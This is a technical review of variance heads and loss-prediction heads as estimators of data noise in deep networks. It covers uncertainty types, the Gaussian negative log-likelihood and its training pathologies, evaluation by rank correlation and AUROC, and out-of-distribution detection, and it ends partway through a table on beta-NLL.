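# Variance heads and loss-prediction heads as estimators of data noise in deep networks

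## Noise in the data, ignorance in the model, and how estimates of each are scored

Uncertainty estimation in deep learning gives each prediction of a neural network a measure of how far to trust it. Some methods add a second output to the network for this purpose. A variance head predicts how noisy the correct answer is for a given input, and a loss head predicts how large the network's own error will be. Both add little to the size of the network. How informative they are for inputs unlike the training data remains an open question.

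Suppose a network that names the animal in a photograph receives two photos. One shows a dog but is so blurred that it could as well show a wolf. The other is a sharp photo of a pangolin, an animal that did not appear in the training photos. The network may well get both wrong, but for unrelated reasons. Only the first photo is noisy data, because the blur has destroyed the detail that would distinguish a dog from a wolf, and ten thousand more photos with the same blur would not restore it. The pangolin photo has all the detail needed, and adding a few hundred labelled pangolins to the training set would probably fix the error.

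Aleatoric uncertainty, as in the blurred photo, comes from noise or ambiguity in the data and remains however much data of the same kind anyone collects. Epistemic uncertainty, as in the pangolin photo, comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. Predictive uncertainty is the total uncertainty about the answer for a particular input. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty with a coin flip and the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili might give even odds in both cases, but they can remove only their doubt about the word, by looking it up in a dictionary.

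Their formal version starts from the distribution $p(y \mid x)$, the probabilities of the possible answers $y$ given the input $x$. Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread of that distribution, which remains even when the distribution is known exactly. Epistemic uncertainty covers two gaps. The best predictor that a given type of model can express may be worse than the ideal one, and the trained network may be worse than that best predictor because the data were few or poor.

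Data noise is "irreducible" only for a fixed set of inputs. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap on one measured feature but separate cleanly when a second is added, and *JUCAL* (2026) makes the same point. The distinction matters in medicine. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications*, de Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro (2023) explain that if a heart recording is itself ambiguous, having a second doctor read the same trace doesn't help, but a new recording might. A doctor's reading does help when the model is uncertain because it lacked training examples. They add that current methods don't distinguish the two cases well enough for anyone to act on the difference.

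In regression, where the target is a number, the usual model is $y = f(x) + \varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ a random error of variance $\sigma^2$. The noise is homoscedastic if $\sigma^2$ is the same for every input, and heteroscedastic if it depends on the input, written $\sigma^2(x)$. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, give the example of estimating depth from a single image, where a richly textured scene with strong vanishing lines should allow a confident estimate but a blank wall should not. They also claimed that aleatoric uncertainty alone cannot identify inputs from outside the training data, and much later work has taken up this claim.

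Researchers dispute the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, collect published definitions that contradict one another. For instance, if someone fits a straight line to data that follow a curve, the leftover error is aleatoric to those who treat the type of model as fixed and epistemic to those who would change it. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that the two terms have to cover more than two distinct quantities. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, want a third category for doubt about whether an input belongs to the model's domain at all. Attempts to compute the two uncertainties separately have also run into problems. One can, however, estimate the spread of $p(y \mid x)$ without relying on the model, by collecting many answers for the same input.

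### The parts of a network

A deep classifier works in two stages. The backbone, the long stack of layers that makes up most of the network, turns the photo into a list of numbers, often a thousand or more. This list is the embedding. Photos with similar content tend to have embeddings that lie close together, so distance in this space offers one way to judge whether an input resembles the training data. The output head, often a single layer, then turns the embedding into one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities:

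$$p_c = \frac{\exp(f_c)}{\sum_k \exp(f_k)}$$

where $f_c$ is the logit of class $c$. Suppose the classes are dog, wolf and cat. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. Logits of 1, 1 and 0 give 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16.

Class entropy condenses such a list into one number, the Shannon entropy of the predicted probabilities:

$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and greatest when all classes are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the first set of probabilities above has an entropy of 0.27 and the second 1.02, and the maximum for three classes is 1.10. Any classifier's probabilities give the entropy without extra training, so it is the natural baseline to compare with a special head.

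Softmax probabilities must add up to one over the classes in the training set, so the network has to divide all the probability for the pangolin among dog, wolf and cat, and it can give most of it to one class. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, which gave its top class a probability of 91% on average.

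A variance head outputs an estimate of $\sigma^2(x)$ alongside the predicted value, so a depth network gives both a distance and a variance for each pixel. It needs no noise labels because it learns from the ordinary targets through the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, which divides each squared error by its predicted variance and adds a term that grows with that variance. A loss-prediction head outputs a single number, a prediction of the network's loss on the input. In *Learning Loss for Active Learning* (2019), this head is a small module that takes features from several layers of the main network and trains alongside it.

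The two outputs therefore have different targets. Noise and the network's own mistakes both raise the loss, and a loss head is not trained to separate them. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) point out in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* that training pushes a loss head towards the pointwise risk, which is the fixed model's expected loss at one input over the labels that input could have.

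### Three tasks and their scores

Papers on uncertainty ask for three different things under the one name, and a number that serves for one may be useless for another.

One task is to measure the noise in the data, and scoring such estimates requires some outside knowledge of that noise. In regression, experimenters can add noise of known variance to artificial data. For photographs, the usual substitute is human disagreement. Mucsányi and colleagues use collections in which several people labelled each image, and take the entropy of those labels. The entropy is zero if ten people all write "dog", and 0.69 if five write "dog" and five write "wolf". The score is Spearman's rank correlation between the estimated uncertainty and the human disagreement across images. It is 1 when the two orderings agree, near 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Ranks are suitable because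 there is no reason to expect a linear relation. Human disagreement is still a rough measure, because Mucsányi and colleagues concede that its exact amount is quite noisy, and annotators agree completely on many images, which leaves long runs of ties.

A second task is to rank the model's predictions so that wrong ones get higher uncertainty than right ones. A user who wants to send uncertain cases to a person needs this ranking and may not care where the uncertainty comes from.

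The third is to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, those drawn from a different distribution than the training data. Whether an input is OOD depends on where it came from, regardless of the network's prediction. In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel treated error detection and OOD detection as separate problems and scored both with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The positives are errors in the first task and OOD inputs in the second. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

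An invented example with five photos shows how the three scores can differ. The training set contains many blurred photos but none with fog or pangolins, and ten people have named the animal in each photo.

| Photo | Uncertainty estimate | Entropy of human labels | Network's answer | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blurred dog | 0.9 | 0.69 | wrong | in-distribution |
| Dog at dusk | 0.6 | 0.50 | right | in-distribution |
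| Cat in artificial fog | 0.4 | 0.33 | right | OOD |
| Sharp pangolin | 0.3 | 0 | wrong | OOD |
| Sharp dog | 0.1 | 0 | right | in-distribution |

For error detection, two wrong answers and three right ones give six pairs. The blurred dog, at 0.9, outscores all three right answers, and the pangolin, at 0.3, outscores only the sharp dog. The wrong answer therefore scores higher in four of the six pairs, for an AUROC of 0.67. For OOD detection, the positives are the foggy cat and the pangolin. Each outscores only the sharp dog, so the AUROC is two out of six, or 0.33, which is worse than guessing. Yet the same five scores are as good as they can be as a measure of noise. Their rank correlation with the human labels is 0.97, and it falls short of 1 only because two photos tie at zero.

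AUROC depends only on how the scores are ordered. The digit classifier that assigned 91% probability to its prediction on random noise could therefore still help separate digits from noise, because its probabilities for real digits were mostly even higher. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an AUROC of 0.90 for telling the two apart. For the same reason, a good AUROC does not show that the score can be read as a probability of being right.

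Selecting a network by OOD detection alone can favor one whose confidence is worse at flagging its own mistakes. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained the same network twice on CIFAR-100, a set of photos in 100 classes, once in the standard way and once with CutMix, which pastes patches of training images into each other. The CutMix network was better at detecting handwritten digits as OOD, but its confidence was less useful for filtering out its mistakes on ordinary CIFAR-100 photos.

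*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) describes two ways an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector fails as an error detector. It rejects unusual inputs that the model handles correctly, which wastes good predictions, and it accepts familiar-looking inputs that the model gets wrong, which can be dangerous. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, go further and object that many OOD papers state the goal of catching a classifier's failures but then test something else. That objection seems right for systems with a defined classification task. It has less force when the purpose is to find gaps in the training data, because the input's origin is then what one wants to know.

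Most OOD detectors use a classifier's embedding or logits. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), they can only establish whether an input produces unusual features or an unconfident prediction, not whether it comes from another distribution. For example, if the backbone maps a pangolin to the same place in feature space as dogs, no distance computed in that space will distinguish the pangolin from the dogs.

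### Three kinds of unfamiliar input

"Out-of-distribution" covers inputs with little in common, and results for one sort need not carry over to another.

Corrupted inputs are images of known classes after artificial damage. *TASTE* (2026) uses CIFAR-10-C, a test set that applies 19 kinds of damage, such as blur, fog, snow and compression artefacts, at five levels of severity to the ten-class photo set CIFAR-10. Mucsányi and colleagues take their OOD images from ImageNet-C, the 1,000-class ImageNet equivalent, at the second level of severity, which cuts the network's accuracy by 27%. This kind of OOD input overlaps with noise in the data. Blur removes information whether or not the training set contained blurred photos, so an estimate of noise alone might rise on such images and be mistaken for an OOD detector.

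Inputs from another dataset differ from the training data in almost every way. A common test gives SVHN images of house numbers to a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, whose classes include airplanes, birds and trucks. The two datasets differ in background and colour as well as subject.

Inputs from a new class resemble the training data but show something the network has no label for, like the pangolin. Jaeger and colleagues test this by withholding a random 40% of the classes from training and reintroducing them for testing. Their example is a meerkat shown to a classifier of apes and bears. They also describe a borderline case, an ape whose breed is missing from the training photos, where "ape" is still the correct answer.

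*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large benchmark of detection methods, divides out-of-distribution datasets into near and far. For CIFAR-10, the near group contains images of single objects from other classes, such as bottles and apples, and the far group contains digits, textures and scenery. In the ImageNet tests, AUROC often differed greatly between the two groups, so a high score on far datasets is weak evidence that a method will work on near ones.

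Different kinds of shift also call for different behaviour. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) distinguishes covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the classes do not, from semantic shift, in which new classes appear and the model should make no prediction. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat a blurry photo of a dog as in-distribution and hold that a good system should still classify it as a dog. Mucsányi and colleagues count corrupted photos as out-of-distribution. A detector that flags a foggy photo of a cat is scored as correct in their benchmark, but as raising a false alarm in the version of OpenOOD that counts altered photos of known classes as in-distribution.

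## How a regression network learns to predict a variance for each input

*Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression* (Nix and Weigend, 1994) gave a regression network a variance output alongside its estimate of the mean. Most variance heads today follow the same design.

In their network, the variance output has its own small hidden layer, which receives both the raw input and the features learned for predicting the mean. Results were worse when they connected the variance output directly to the mean's features, which may not suit the variance. They recommend giving each output fully separate hidden units if the mean and variance depend on the input in unrelated ways.

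### The Gaussian loss

Suppose the network outputs a mean $\mu$ and a variance $v$ for an input whose observed target is $y$. If targets follow a normal distribution with that mean and variance, the density at $y$ is

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi v}} \exp\left(-\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2v}\right)$$

Training looks for outputs that make the observed targets as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the negative logarithm of this density. Writing $r = y - \mu$ for the residual and dropping a constant gives the Gaussian negative log-likelihood (Gaussian NLL):

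$$L = \frac{1}{2}\left[\log v + \frac{r^2}{v}\right]$$

If $v$ is the same fixed number for every input, only the $r^2$ term varies and the loss reduces to ordinary squared error. Squared-error training therefore amounts to assuming that all inputs are equally noisy.

Once $v$ can vary, the two terms work against each other. A larger $v$ shrinks the second term and raises the first. The gradients show where they balance:

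$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mu} = -\frac{r}{v}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = \frac{v - r^2}{2v^2}$$

Gradient descent moves each output against its gradient. The predicted mean therefore rises when the target is above it, and $v$ rises when it is smaller than $r^2$ and falls when it is larger. The signs are worth deriving by hand because papers print them inconsistently. Nix and Weigend print the training steps, which have the opposite signs to the gradients. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) gives the gradient in the mean with its sign reversed.

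For a single target with a residual of 2, the loss behaves as follows.

| Predicted variance $v$ | Loss | Gradient in $v$ | Gradient in $\log v$ | Pull on the mean, $r/v$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.00 | −1.50 | −1.50 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 1.19 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 1.51 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.13 |

The variance that minimizes the loss for one point is its squared residual, here 4. This is a poor noise estimate because it rests on a single draw. Suppose instead that the same input appears four times in the training data, with residuals of −3, −1, 1 and 3. The squared residuals average 5, so the average loss is $\frac{1}{2}[\log v + 5/v]$, which is lowest at $v = 5$. In general, the best variance for an input is its average squared residual.

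The squared residual therefore substitutes for a noise label, and it is available as soon as the network makes a prediction. Nix and Weigend describe it as a target that maximum likelihood has "invented".

Real inputs seldom repeat exactly, so the head has to pool squared residuals over similar inputs. It can do this because its output usually changes gradually as the input changes. A network flexible enough to fit every training target exactly leaves no residuals to pool, and its predicted variance collapses towards zero. The next section covers this and other training failures.

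Nix and Weigend guarded against this by training in three phases. They first fitted the mean by squared error on half of the data. They then froze the mean and fitted the variance to the squared residuals on the held-out half. In the last phase, they split the data again and trained the mean and variance together on the full loss.

Their first test used artificial data, $y = \sin(3x)\sin(5x)$ plus normal noise whose variance changed with $x$, from 0.02 to about 1. They trained the network on 1,000 points and tested it on 100,000 new ones. About 67.0% of the targets lay within one predicted standard deviation of the predicted mean and 94.6% within two, compared with 68.3% and 95.4% for an exact normal distribution. The squared error of the predicted mean, as a share of the overall variance of the targets, fell from 0.593 after the first phase to 0.570 after the third. The lowest achievable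 value given the noise was 0.563.

### Noise plus squared bias

The optimum is the average squared residual, and a residual contains more than noise. If the data follow $y = f(x) + \varepsilon$ with noise variance $\sigma^2(x)$, and the predicted mean is off by $b(x) = f(x) - \mu(x)$, the residual is $b + \varepsilon$, and

$$v^*(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[(b + \varepsilon)^2\right] = b(x)^2 + 2\,b(x)\,\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon] + \sigma^2(x) = \sigma^2(x) + b(x)^2$$

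The middle term vanishes because the noise averages to zero. In the example with four targets, lowering the predicted mean by 2 changes the residuals from −3, −1, 1 and 3 to −1, 1, 3 and 5. Their squares now average 9, which is the old variance of 5 plus $2^2$, even though the noise in the data has not changed.

A variance head therefore measures the size of the network's residual error, which equals the noise in the data only where the predicted mean is right. Nix and Weigend describe the predicted error as the sum of system noise and "model misspecification". In their second test, the network predicted the next value in a recording of a laser's intensity. The only noise they had to account for was the rounding error of an 8-bit sensor, which was at most half a unit and roughly the same everywhere. Yet the predicted standard deviation ranged from 0.5, a floor they had imposed, to almost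 7. Since the noise was roughly constant, they attributed the variation to the network modelling the laser badly in some places, for example around sudden changes in the size of the oscillation.

Many later papers call the same output aleatoric uncertainty, which is accurate only if $b$ is negligible. Better training or more data could reduce $b^2$, so it is epistemic by the usual definition. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *One step closer to unbiased aleatoric uncertainty estimation*, derived the formula and measured how large the excess can be. Using a trained network that estimates depth from indoor photos, they added normal noise of known variance to the depth labels and fitted a variance while keeping the depth predictions fixed.

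| Variance of the added noise | Fitted variance | Excess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.105 | 0.095 |
| 0.25 | 0.344 | 0.094 |
| 1.00 | 1.093 | 0.093 |

The excess is nearly constant, as the formula predicts when the mean does not change. It matters little when the noise is large, but at the lowest noise level the estimate is ten times too high. The network may not account for all of the 0.09, because the depth sensor that produced the original labels presumably had some noise too.

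One method reduces the excess by estimating the noise in each label separately and requiring these estimates, once scaled, to have a mean of zero and a variance of one over the dataset. This reduced the lowest figure from 0.105 to 0.021. In the simplest case, the method removes only error that is the same for all inputs. If the network's predictions are too high on some inputs and too low on others, the error that varies between inputs stays in the estimate.

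Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) give an example in which the error varies in *Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Methods Are Fundamentally Incomplete*. Their target is a curve that swings up and down about seven times between $x = 0$ and $x = 0.4$ and then flattens out. The noise has variance $x^4$, so it is almost zero where the curve swings and large where it is flat. They trained a deep ensemble, a set of networks that learn from the same data but start from different random weights, and averaged the variance outputs. The networks smoothed over the swings, and the estimated noise there was far above the true level. The disagreement between the networks' means, the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty in an ensemble, stayed low there. Anyone relying on these two estimates would wrongly conclude that the data in that region were noisy and that the model fit the curve well.

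A more flexible network may not solve the problem. Jiménez and colleagues point out that the constraints that keep a network from overfitting a finite dataset also bias its predicted mean, even when the network could represent the true curve.

### Other outputs and other distributions

A variance must be positive, but the last layer of a network can output any real number. Nix and Weigend passed this number through an exponential. Kendall and Gal do the equivalent by letting the network output $s = \log v$ and writing the loss as

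$$L = \frac{1}{2}\left[s + r^2 e^{-s}\right]$$

This form also avoids dividing by a variance that is too close to zero, and its gradients are more even. In the table for a residual of 2, variances of 1 and 16 are both wrong by a factor of four, but the gradient in $v$ is 64 times weaker at 16 than at 1. In $\log v$ it is only four times weaker, so training corrects an overestimate much sooner. An existing network needs only a small change, which *Lightweight Probabilistic Deep Networks* (Gast and Roth, 2018) describes as doubling the number of outputs in the last layer and reading half of them as log variances.

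Jordahn and colleagues use the softplus function instead, $v = \log(1 + e^z)$, where $z$ is the raw output. Softplus is close to $e^z$ when $z$ is very negative and close to $z$ when $z$ is large. A raw output of 10 gives a variance of about 10 under softplus and about 22,000 under the exponential, so an occasional very large output does less damage.

The normal distribution is itself a choice. Squared residuals give great weight to a few large errors, and computer vision researchers often prefer absolute ones. The matching distribution is the Laplace, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. With a scale $c$ in place of the variance, its loss is

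$$L = \log c + \frac{|r|}{c}$$

Here the best $c$ is the average absolute residual, and the first output converges to the median of the answers instead of the mean. For residuals of −3, −1, 1 and 3, the best $c$ is 2. A Laplace distribution with that scale has variance $2c^2 = 8$, whereas the Gaussian loss gave 5 for the same residuals. A predicted variance thus depends partly on the distribution the designer assumed, so comparing raw values between papers can be misleading.

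Kendall and Gal derived their method with the Gaussian loss but used the Laplace version in their experiments because they found that it typically worked better for vision. They wrote the Laplace scale as $\sigma^2$ in the draft they submitted for review. The scale that minimises this loss is an average absolute error, in metres for a depth network, so the quantity they label a variance is not strictly one.

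Networks with several outputs raise the question of whether the errors go together. Optical flow, the apparent motion of each pixel between two video frames, has a horizontal and a vertical component, and an error in one may make an error in the other more likely. Nix and Weigend noted that their method extends to a full covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which holds a variance for each output and a covariance for each pair. With $r$ now a vector of residuals, the loss becomes

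$$L = \frac{1}{2}\left[\log \det \Sigma + r^\top \Sigma^{-1} r\right]$$

By the same argument as before, the optimum is the covariance of the noise plus $b b^\top$. If the predicted mean is wrong in two outputs at once, the head will therefore predict a correlation that may not exist in the noise. The main obstacle in practice is the size of the covariance matrix, which has $k(k+1)/2$ separate entries for $k$ outputs. That is 3 entries for optical flow at one pixel but more than three million for a spectrum with 2,560 channels.

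Gast and Roth kept only the diagonal of the covariance matrix, with one spread for each direction of motion, and used a Laplace-type distribution. On a test set of synthetic images, the average distance between predicted and true motion fell from 2.38 to 2.15 pixels. The network slowed only from 106 to 101 frames per second.

### Loss attenuation and the depth results of 2017

That improvement in the motion estimates themselves, like the one in Nix and Weigend's first test, comes from a side effect of the loss. Each data point pulls on the predicted mean in proportion to $r/v$, its residual divided by its predicted variance. A residual of 2 pulls sixteen times harder where the predicted variance is 1 than where it is 16, so training gives more weight to the inputs the network can predict well. Nix and Weigend called this "weighted regression". Kendall and Gal call it "loss attenuation" and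 argue that it makes training more robust, since a wrong label in a region of high predicted variance does little harm.

According to Gast and Roth, the network can reduce its loss on a difficult input by improving the mean or by raising the variance. The $\log v$ term penalizes high variance. Without it, the network could make the loss vanish by predicting infinite variance everywhere. Even with this term, an input that is merely hard to learn can get a high variance early in training and then receive too little weight for its predicted mean to improve.

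Kendall and Gal tested the idea by training DenseNet, a convolutional network, to estimate depth from single photographs. They used Make3D, which has 400 training images with depths from a laser scanner, and NYUv2, which shows indoor scenes. Relative error is the average error as a fraction of the true depth, and root-mean-square (RMS) error gives more weight to large mistakes.

| Dataset | Error measure | Without variance head | With variance head |
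| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Make3D | Relative | 0.167 | 0.149 |
| Make3D | RMS | 3.92 | 3.93 |
| NYUv2 | Relative | 0.117 | 0.112 |
| NYUv2 | RMS | 0.517 | 0.508 |

These were record scores in 2017, and much better depth networks have appeared since. They are still useful as evidence about attenuation, which helped in three of the four comparisons. It did not help RMS error on Make3D, probably because distant points dominate this measure and the head predicted high variance for them, so training gave them less weight.

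The predicted variance was also high on reflective surfaces and at the edges where one object hides another. Kendall and Gal take this as a sign that the head captures what is inherently difficult about the task. But they also note that depth networks commonly fail in those places, and under the formula $\sigma^2 + b^2$, either inherent difficulty or the network's own errors would raise the predicted variance there. Another finding also suggests that the head captures more than data noise. Kendall and Gal compared it with a measure of epistemic uncertainty that runs the network many times with randomly chosen units switched off. When each was the only measure in its network, the two ranked pixels by reliability similarly. Kendall and Gal suggest that when a network models only one kind of uncertainty, its estimate partly makes up for the missing one.

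### Fusion plasma and radio signals

A recent application to nuclear fusion lets us separate the benefit of attenuation from the benefit of knowing the variance. Physicists measure the temperature of electrons in a plasma by shining a laser into it and recording the spectrum of the scattered light. They then compare this spectrum with those that many candidate temperatures and densities would produce. With a full physical simulation, this takes about 11 hours. Zhang, Mamada and colleagues (2026), in *Heteroscedastic Neural Surrogate Modeling for Robust and Rapid Bayesian Inference*, cut the time to 26 seconds by replacing the simulation with a network that predicts a mean and a log variance for each of 2,560 wavelength channels. The search uses the variances to decide how much a mismatch in each channel should count, which is useful because the channels at the edges of the spectrum are very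 noisy.

They ran 20 trials with different random noise and a true temperature of 6,000 electronvolts (eV). The typical error was 84 eV with the network trained on the Gaussian NLL, compared with 105 eV with a similar network trained on squared error. When they ignored the first network's variances during the search, the error rose only to 86 eV. About nine tenths of the gain therefore came from the better mean that attenuation produced, and little from using the variances afterwards. However, all 20 trials had the same true temperature, and a difference of 2 eV is too small to mean much in so few trials.

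Path loss is the weakening of a radio signal between transmitter and receiver, measured in decibels (dB). Radio engineers want its variance as well as its predicted value, because planners add a safety margin to the prediction. In *Heteroscedastic Neural Networks for Path Loss Prediction with Link-Specific Uncertainty*, Ethier (2025) trained a network with about 4,500 parameters to predict both from the frequency, the distance and the total depth of the obstructions between transmitter and receiver. The data were 720,000 measurements from drives around six British towns and cities, and Ethier tested each network on a place that was not in its training data.

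The typical error was 7.4 dB, the same as for a comparable network with a constant variance. The variance head's 95% intervals contained 95.1% of the measurements and were 29.6 dB wide on average. The constant-variance network's intervals were 27.0 dB wide and contained 93.2%. Slightly wider constant intervals might also have reached 95%, so coverage alone does not show that the head gives the wide intervals to the right links. Unlike constant-variance intervals, the head's intervals can change in width from place to place, and on a map of one square kilometre of a city they ranged from 25 to 45 dB.

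Ethier also noticed that the head predicted the highest variances for links that should be easy, such as those with a clear line of sight from transmitter to receiver, which were very rare in the training data. Ethier concludes that these variances reflected gaps in what the model had learned rather than unpredictable radio propagation, and recommends using the head to decide where to collect more data. The squared-bias term can explain this simply: the network probably predicted the mean poorly on these rare links, and the head learned the resulting errors as variance. This explanation requires at least some such links in the training set.

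## Why training a variance head goes wrong, and the repairs

A variance head learns from the network's own squared residuals, so whatever distorts the residuals also distorts the variance it predicts. Jordahn and colleagues describe three ways this happens. A large network can fit its training targets exactly, leaving no residuals to learn from. The Gaussian loss can stop the mean from improving on inputs with a high predicted variance. The features a network learns for the mean may lack the information that the variance depends on. Each problem has its own repairs, and a repair for one can make another worse.

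### Variance collapse

When the predicted variance matches a training point's squared residual $r^2$, the loss is $\frac{1}{2}[\log r^2 + 1]$. A residual of 0.1 gives a loss of −1.80, and a residual of 0.01 gives −4.11. Each further tenfold cut in the residual lowers the loss by another 2.30, so the loss has no lower bound. A network with enough parameters to fit every target exactly can therefore keep reducing its training loss by shrinking residuals and variances together.

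Underestimating the variance can make the loss on new data very large. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1, but the network has fitted its training targets to within 0.01 and so predicts a variance of 0.0001. On a new input with a residual of 1, the loss is $\frac{1}{2}[\log 0.0001 + 10{,}000]$, or about 4,995, compared with 0.5 for the correct variance of 1.

Jordahn and colleagues saw this on QM9, a dataset of small molecules with calculated chemical properties. They used the ordinary Gaussian NLL to train a network to predict the HOMO energy, which is the energy of the highest orbital that holds electrons. Its average loss on test molecules was 281. When they multiplied all its predicted variances by one constant, chosen on held-out molecules, the loss fell to −1.94. (The best constant is the average of $r^2/v$ over the held-out data.) Collapse had ruined the scale of the variances,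 but enough of the differences between molecules survived to be useful. On California house prices, the same correction only lowered the loss from 0.68 to 0.55. Jordahn and colleagues suggest that training on this dataset stopped before the network could fit every target.

A network can also underestimate variances when it doesn't fit its targets exactly. About 68% of draws from a normal distribution lie within one standard deviation of the mean, so about two thirds of individual squared residuals are smaller than the true variance. If the estimate at an input depends on only a few training points, it will usually be too low. Detlefsen, Jørgensen and Hauberg (2019), in *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks*, add that a single observation gives no information about the variance if the mean is also being fitted, because the mean can match the observation exactly.

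They therefore never update the two outputs at once. Common practice is to train the mean alone for a while and then train both together. Detlefsen and colleagues alternate instead, keeping the ordinary Gaussian NLL but holding one set of parameters fixed while the other changes:

$$\min_{\theta_\mu} L(\theta_\mu, \theta_v) \ \text{ with } \theta_v \text{ fixed}, \qquad \min_{\theta_v} L(\theta_\mu, \theta_v) \ \text{ with } \theta_\mu \text{ fixed}$$

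Here $\theta_\mu$ and $\theta_v$ are the parameters behind the mean and the variance. The method also uses a sampler that fills each training batch with points that are close together, so that the batch contains several residuals from the same region. The sampler reweights the points to keep the loss unbiased. The method also replaces the single predicted variance with a predicted distribution over variances, which changes the predictive distribution from a normal to a Student's t, which has heavier tails.

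When they tested the changes separately on four datasets, the sampler and the distribution over variances helped most. Alternating between the mean and the variance helped less, which is unsurprising. Both steps use the same training points, so the residuals can still vanish, and the gradient of the mean still contains $1/v$ when the mean is updated. Nix and Weigend's middle phase deals with the vanishing residuals more directly by fitting the variance on data that was not used to fit the mean.

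### Regularisation and its sharp boundaries

Another way to prevent collapse is to penalise large weights, which keeps both outputs from following every point. Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, use separate networks for the mean and the variance and give each its own penalty:

$$L + \lambda_\mu \lVert \theta_\mu \rVert^2 + \lambda_v \lVert \theta_v \rVert^2$$

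A penalty on the mean alone is not enough. Even a flat line is likely to pass almost exactly through some training point, especially if the targets are centred on zero, and an unpenalised variance can shrink without limit there. It is also hard to find the right balance, because the network can fail in several opposite ways.

| Penalties | Predicted mean | Predicted variance |
| --- | --- | --- |
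| Heavy on both | Flat | Constant |
| Heavy on the mean, lighter on the variance | Flat | Absorbs the trend as if it were noise |
| Very light on the mean | Passes through every target | Close to zero |
| Moderate on the mean, very light on the variance | Smooth | Matches each squared residual |
| Balanced | Follows the trend | Follows the noise |

Small changes in the penalties can move a network abruptly from one row to another, which Wong-Toi and colleagues compare to a phase transition in physics. To check whether the pattern depends on the architecture, they replaced the networks with arbitrary smooth functions, penalised their steepness, solved numerically for the best pair, and found the same regions. In the equations, a given penalty also has more effect where training inputs are sparse, so the fitted curves are simpler there.

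They then rewrite the objective with two numbers between 0 and 1:

$$\rho L + (1-\rho)\left[\gamma \lVert \theta_\mu \rVert^2 + (1-\gamma) \lVert \theta_v \rVert^2\right]$$

The number $\rho$ sets the weight of the data relative to the penalties, and $\gamma$ sets how much of the penalty falls on the mean. In the experiments, the line $\rho = 1 - \gamma$ always crossed the balanced region. Someone trying 20 values of each number can therefore train 20 networks along this line instead of 400 across the whole square.

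Jordahn and colleagues object that twenty training runs are still too many for a very large model. They also doubt that the mean should be penalized. Very large networks often predict better on new data after they have fitted every training point, so a penalty strong enough to prevent an exact fit might make the mean worse.

### Starvation of the mean

Loss attenuation, the pull of $r/v$ on the predicted mean, is harmful when the predicted variance is high only because the network has not yet learned that part of the data.

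*On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) shows that training with the Gaussian NLL can leave the mean poorly fitted even on a problem that should be easy. The data follow $y = 0.4\sin(2\pi x)$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. A network trained with squared error found the best possible mean in 100,000 updates, but with the Gaussian NLL it had still not fitted part of the curve after 10 million.

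Early in training, the network fits a roughly straight line through the waves, and the predicted variance rises to match the large residuals. This state is fairly stable because errors above and below the line cancel out. Eventually the network starts to fit the curve in one place. The residuals there shrink, the variance shrinks with them, and the gradients from those points on the predicted mean grow. If the variance matches the squared residual, the size of the gradient is $r/r^2 = 1/r$, so the points with the smallest errors have the largest gradients. A residual of 0.01 then gives a gradient of 100, and a residual of 0.3 gives 3.3. Under squared error, the gradients would be 0.01 and 0.3.

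Seitzer and colleagues describe the effect as a change in how often each point is sampled. Late in training, points in the badly fitted region had about a hundredth of the influence they would have under uniform sampling. The same thing happened in a task where a network had to predict how an object moves when an agent pushes it. Trained with the Gaussian NLL, the network predicted high variance for the fraction of the data in which something physically interesting happened, and those cases had little influence on training.

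Their repair, β-NLL, multiplies each point's loss by a power of its own predicted variance:

$$L_\beta = \mathrm{sg}\!\left[v^{\beta}\right] \cdot \frac{1}{2}\left[\log v + \frac{r^2}{v}\right]$$

The symbol sg marks a stop-gradient, a block that keeps one part of a loss from changing the parameters behind it. The factor $v^\beta$ therefore sets the weight of each point, but the network cannot lower its loss by changing the factor. The pull on the mean becomes $r/v^{1-\beta}$. For a residual of 1, it has these values:

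| $\beta$ | Pull at $v = 1$ | Pull at $v = 100$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
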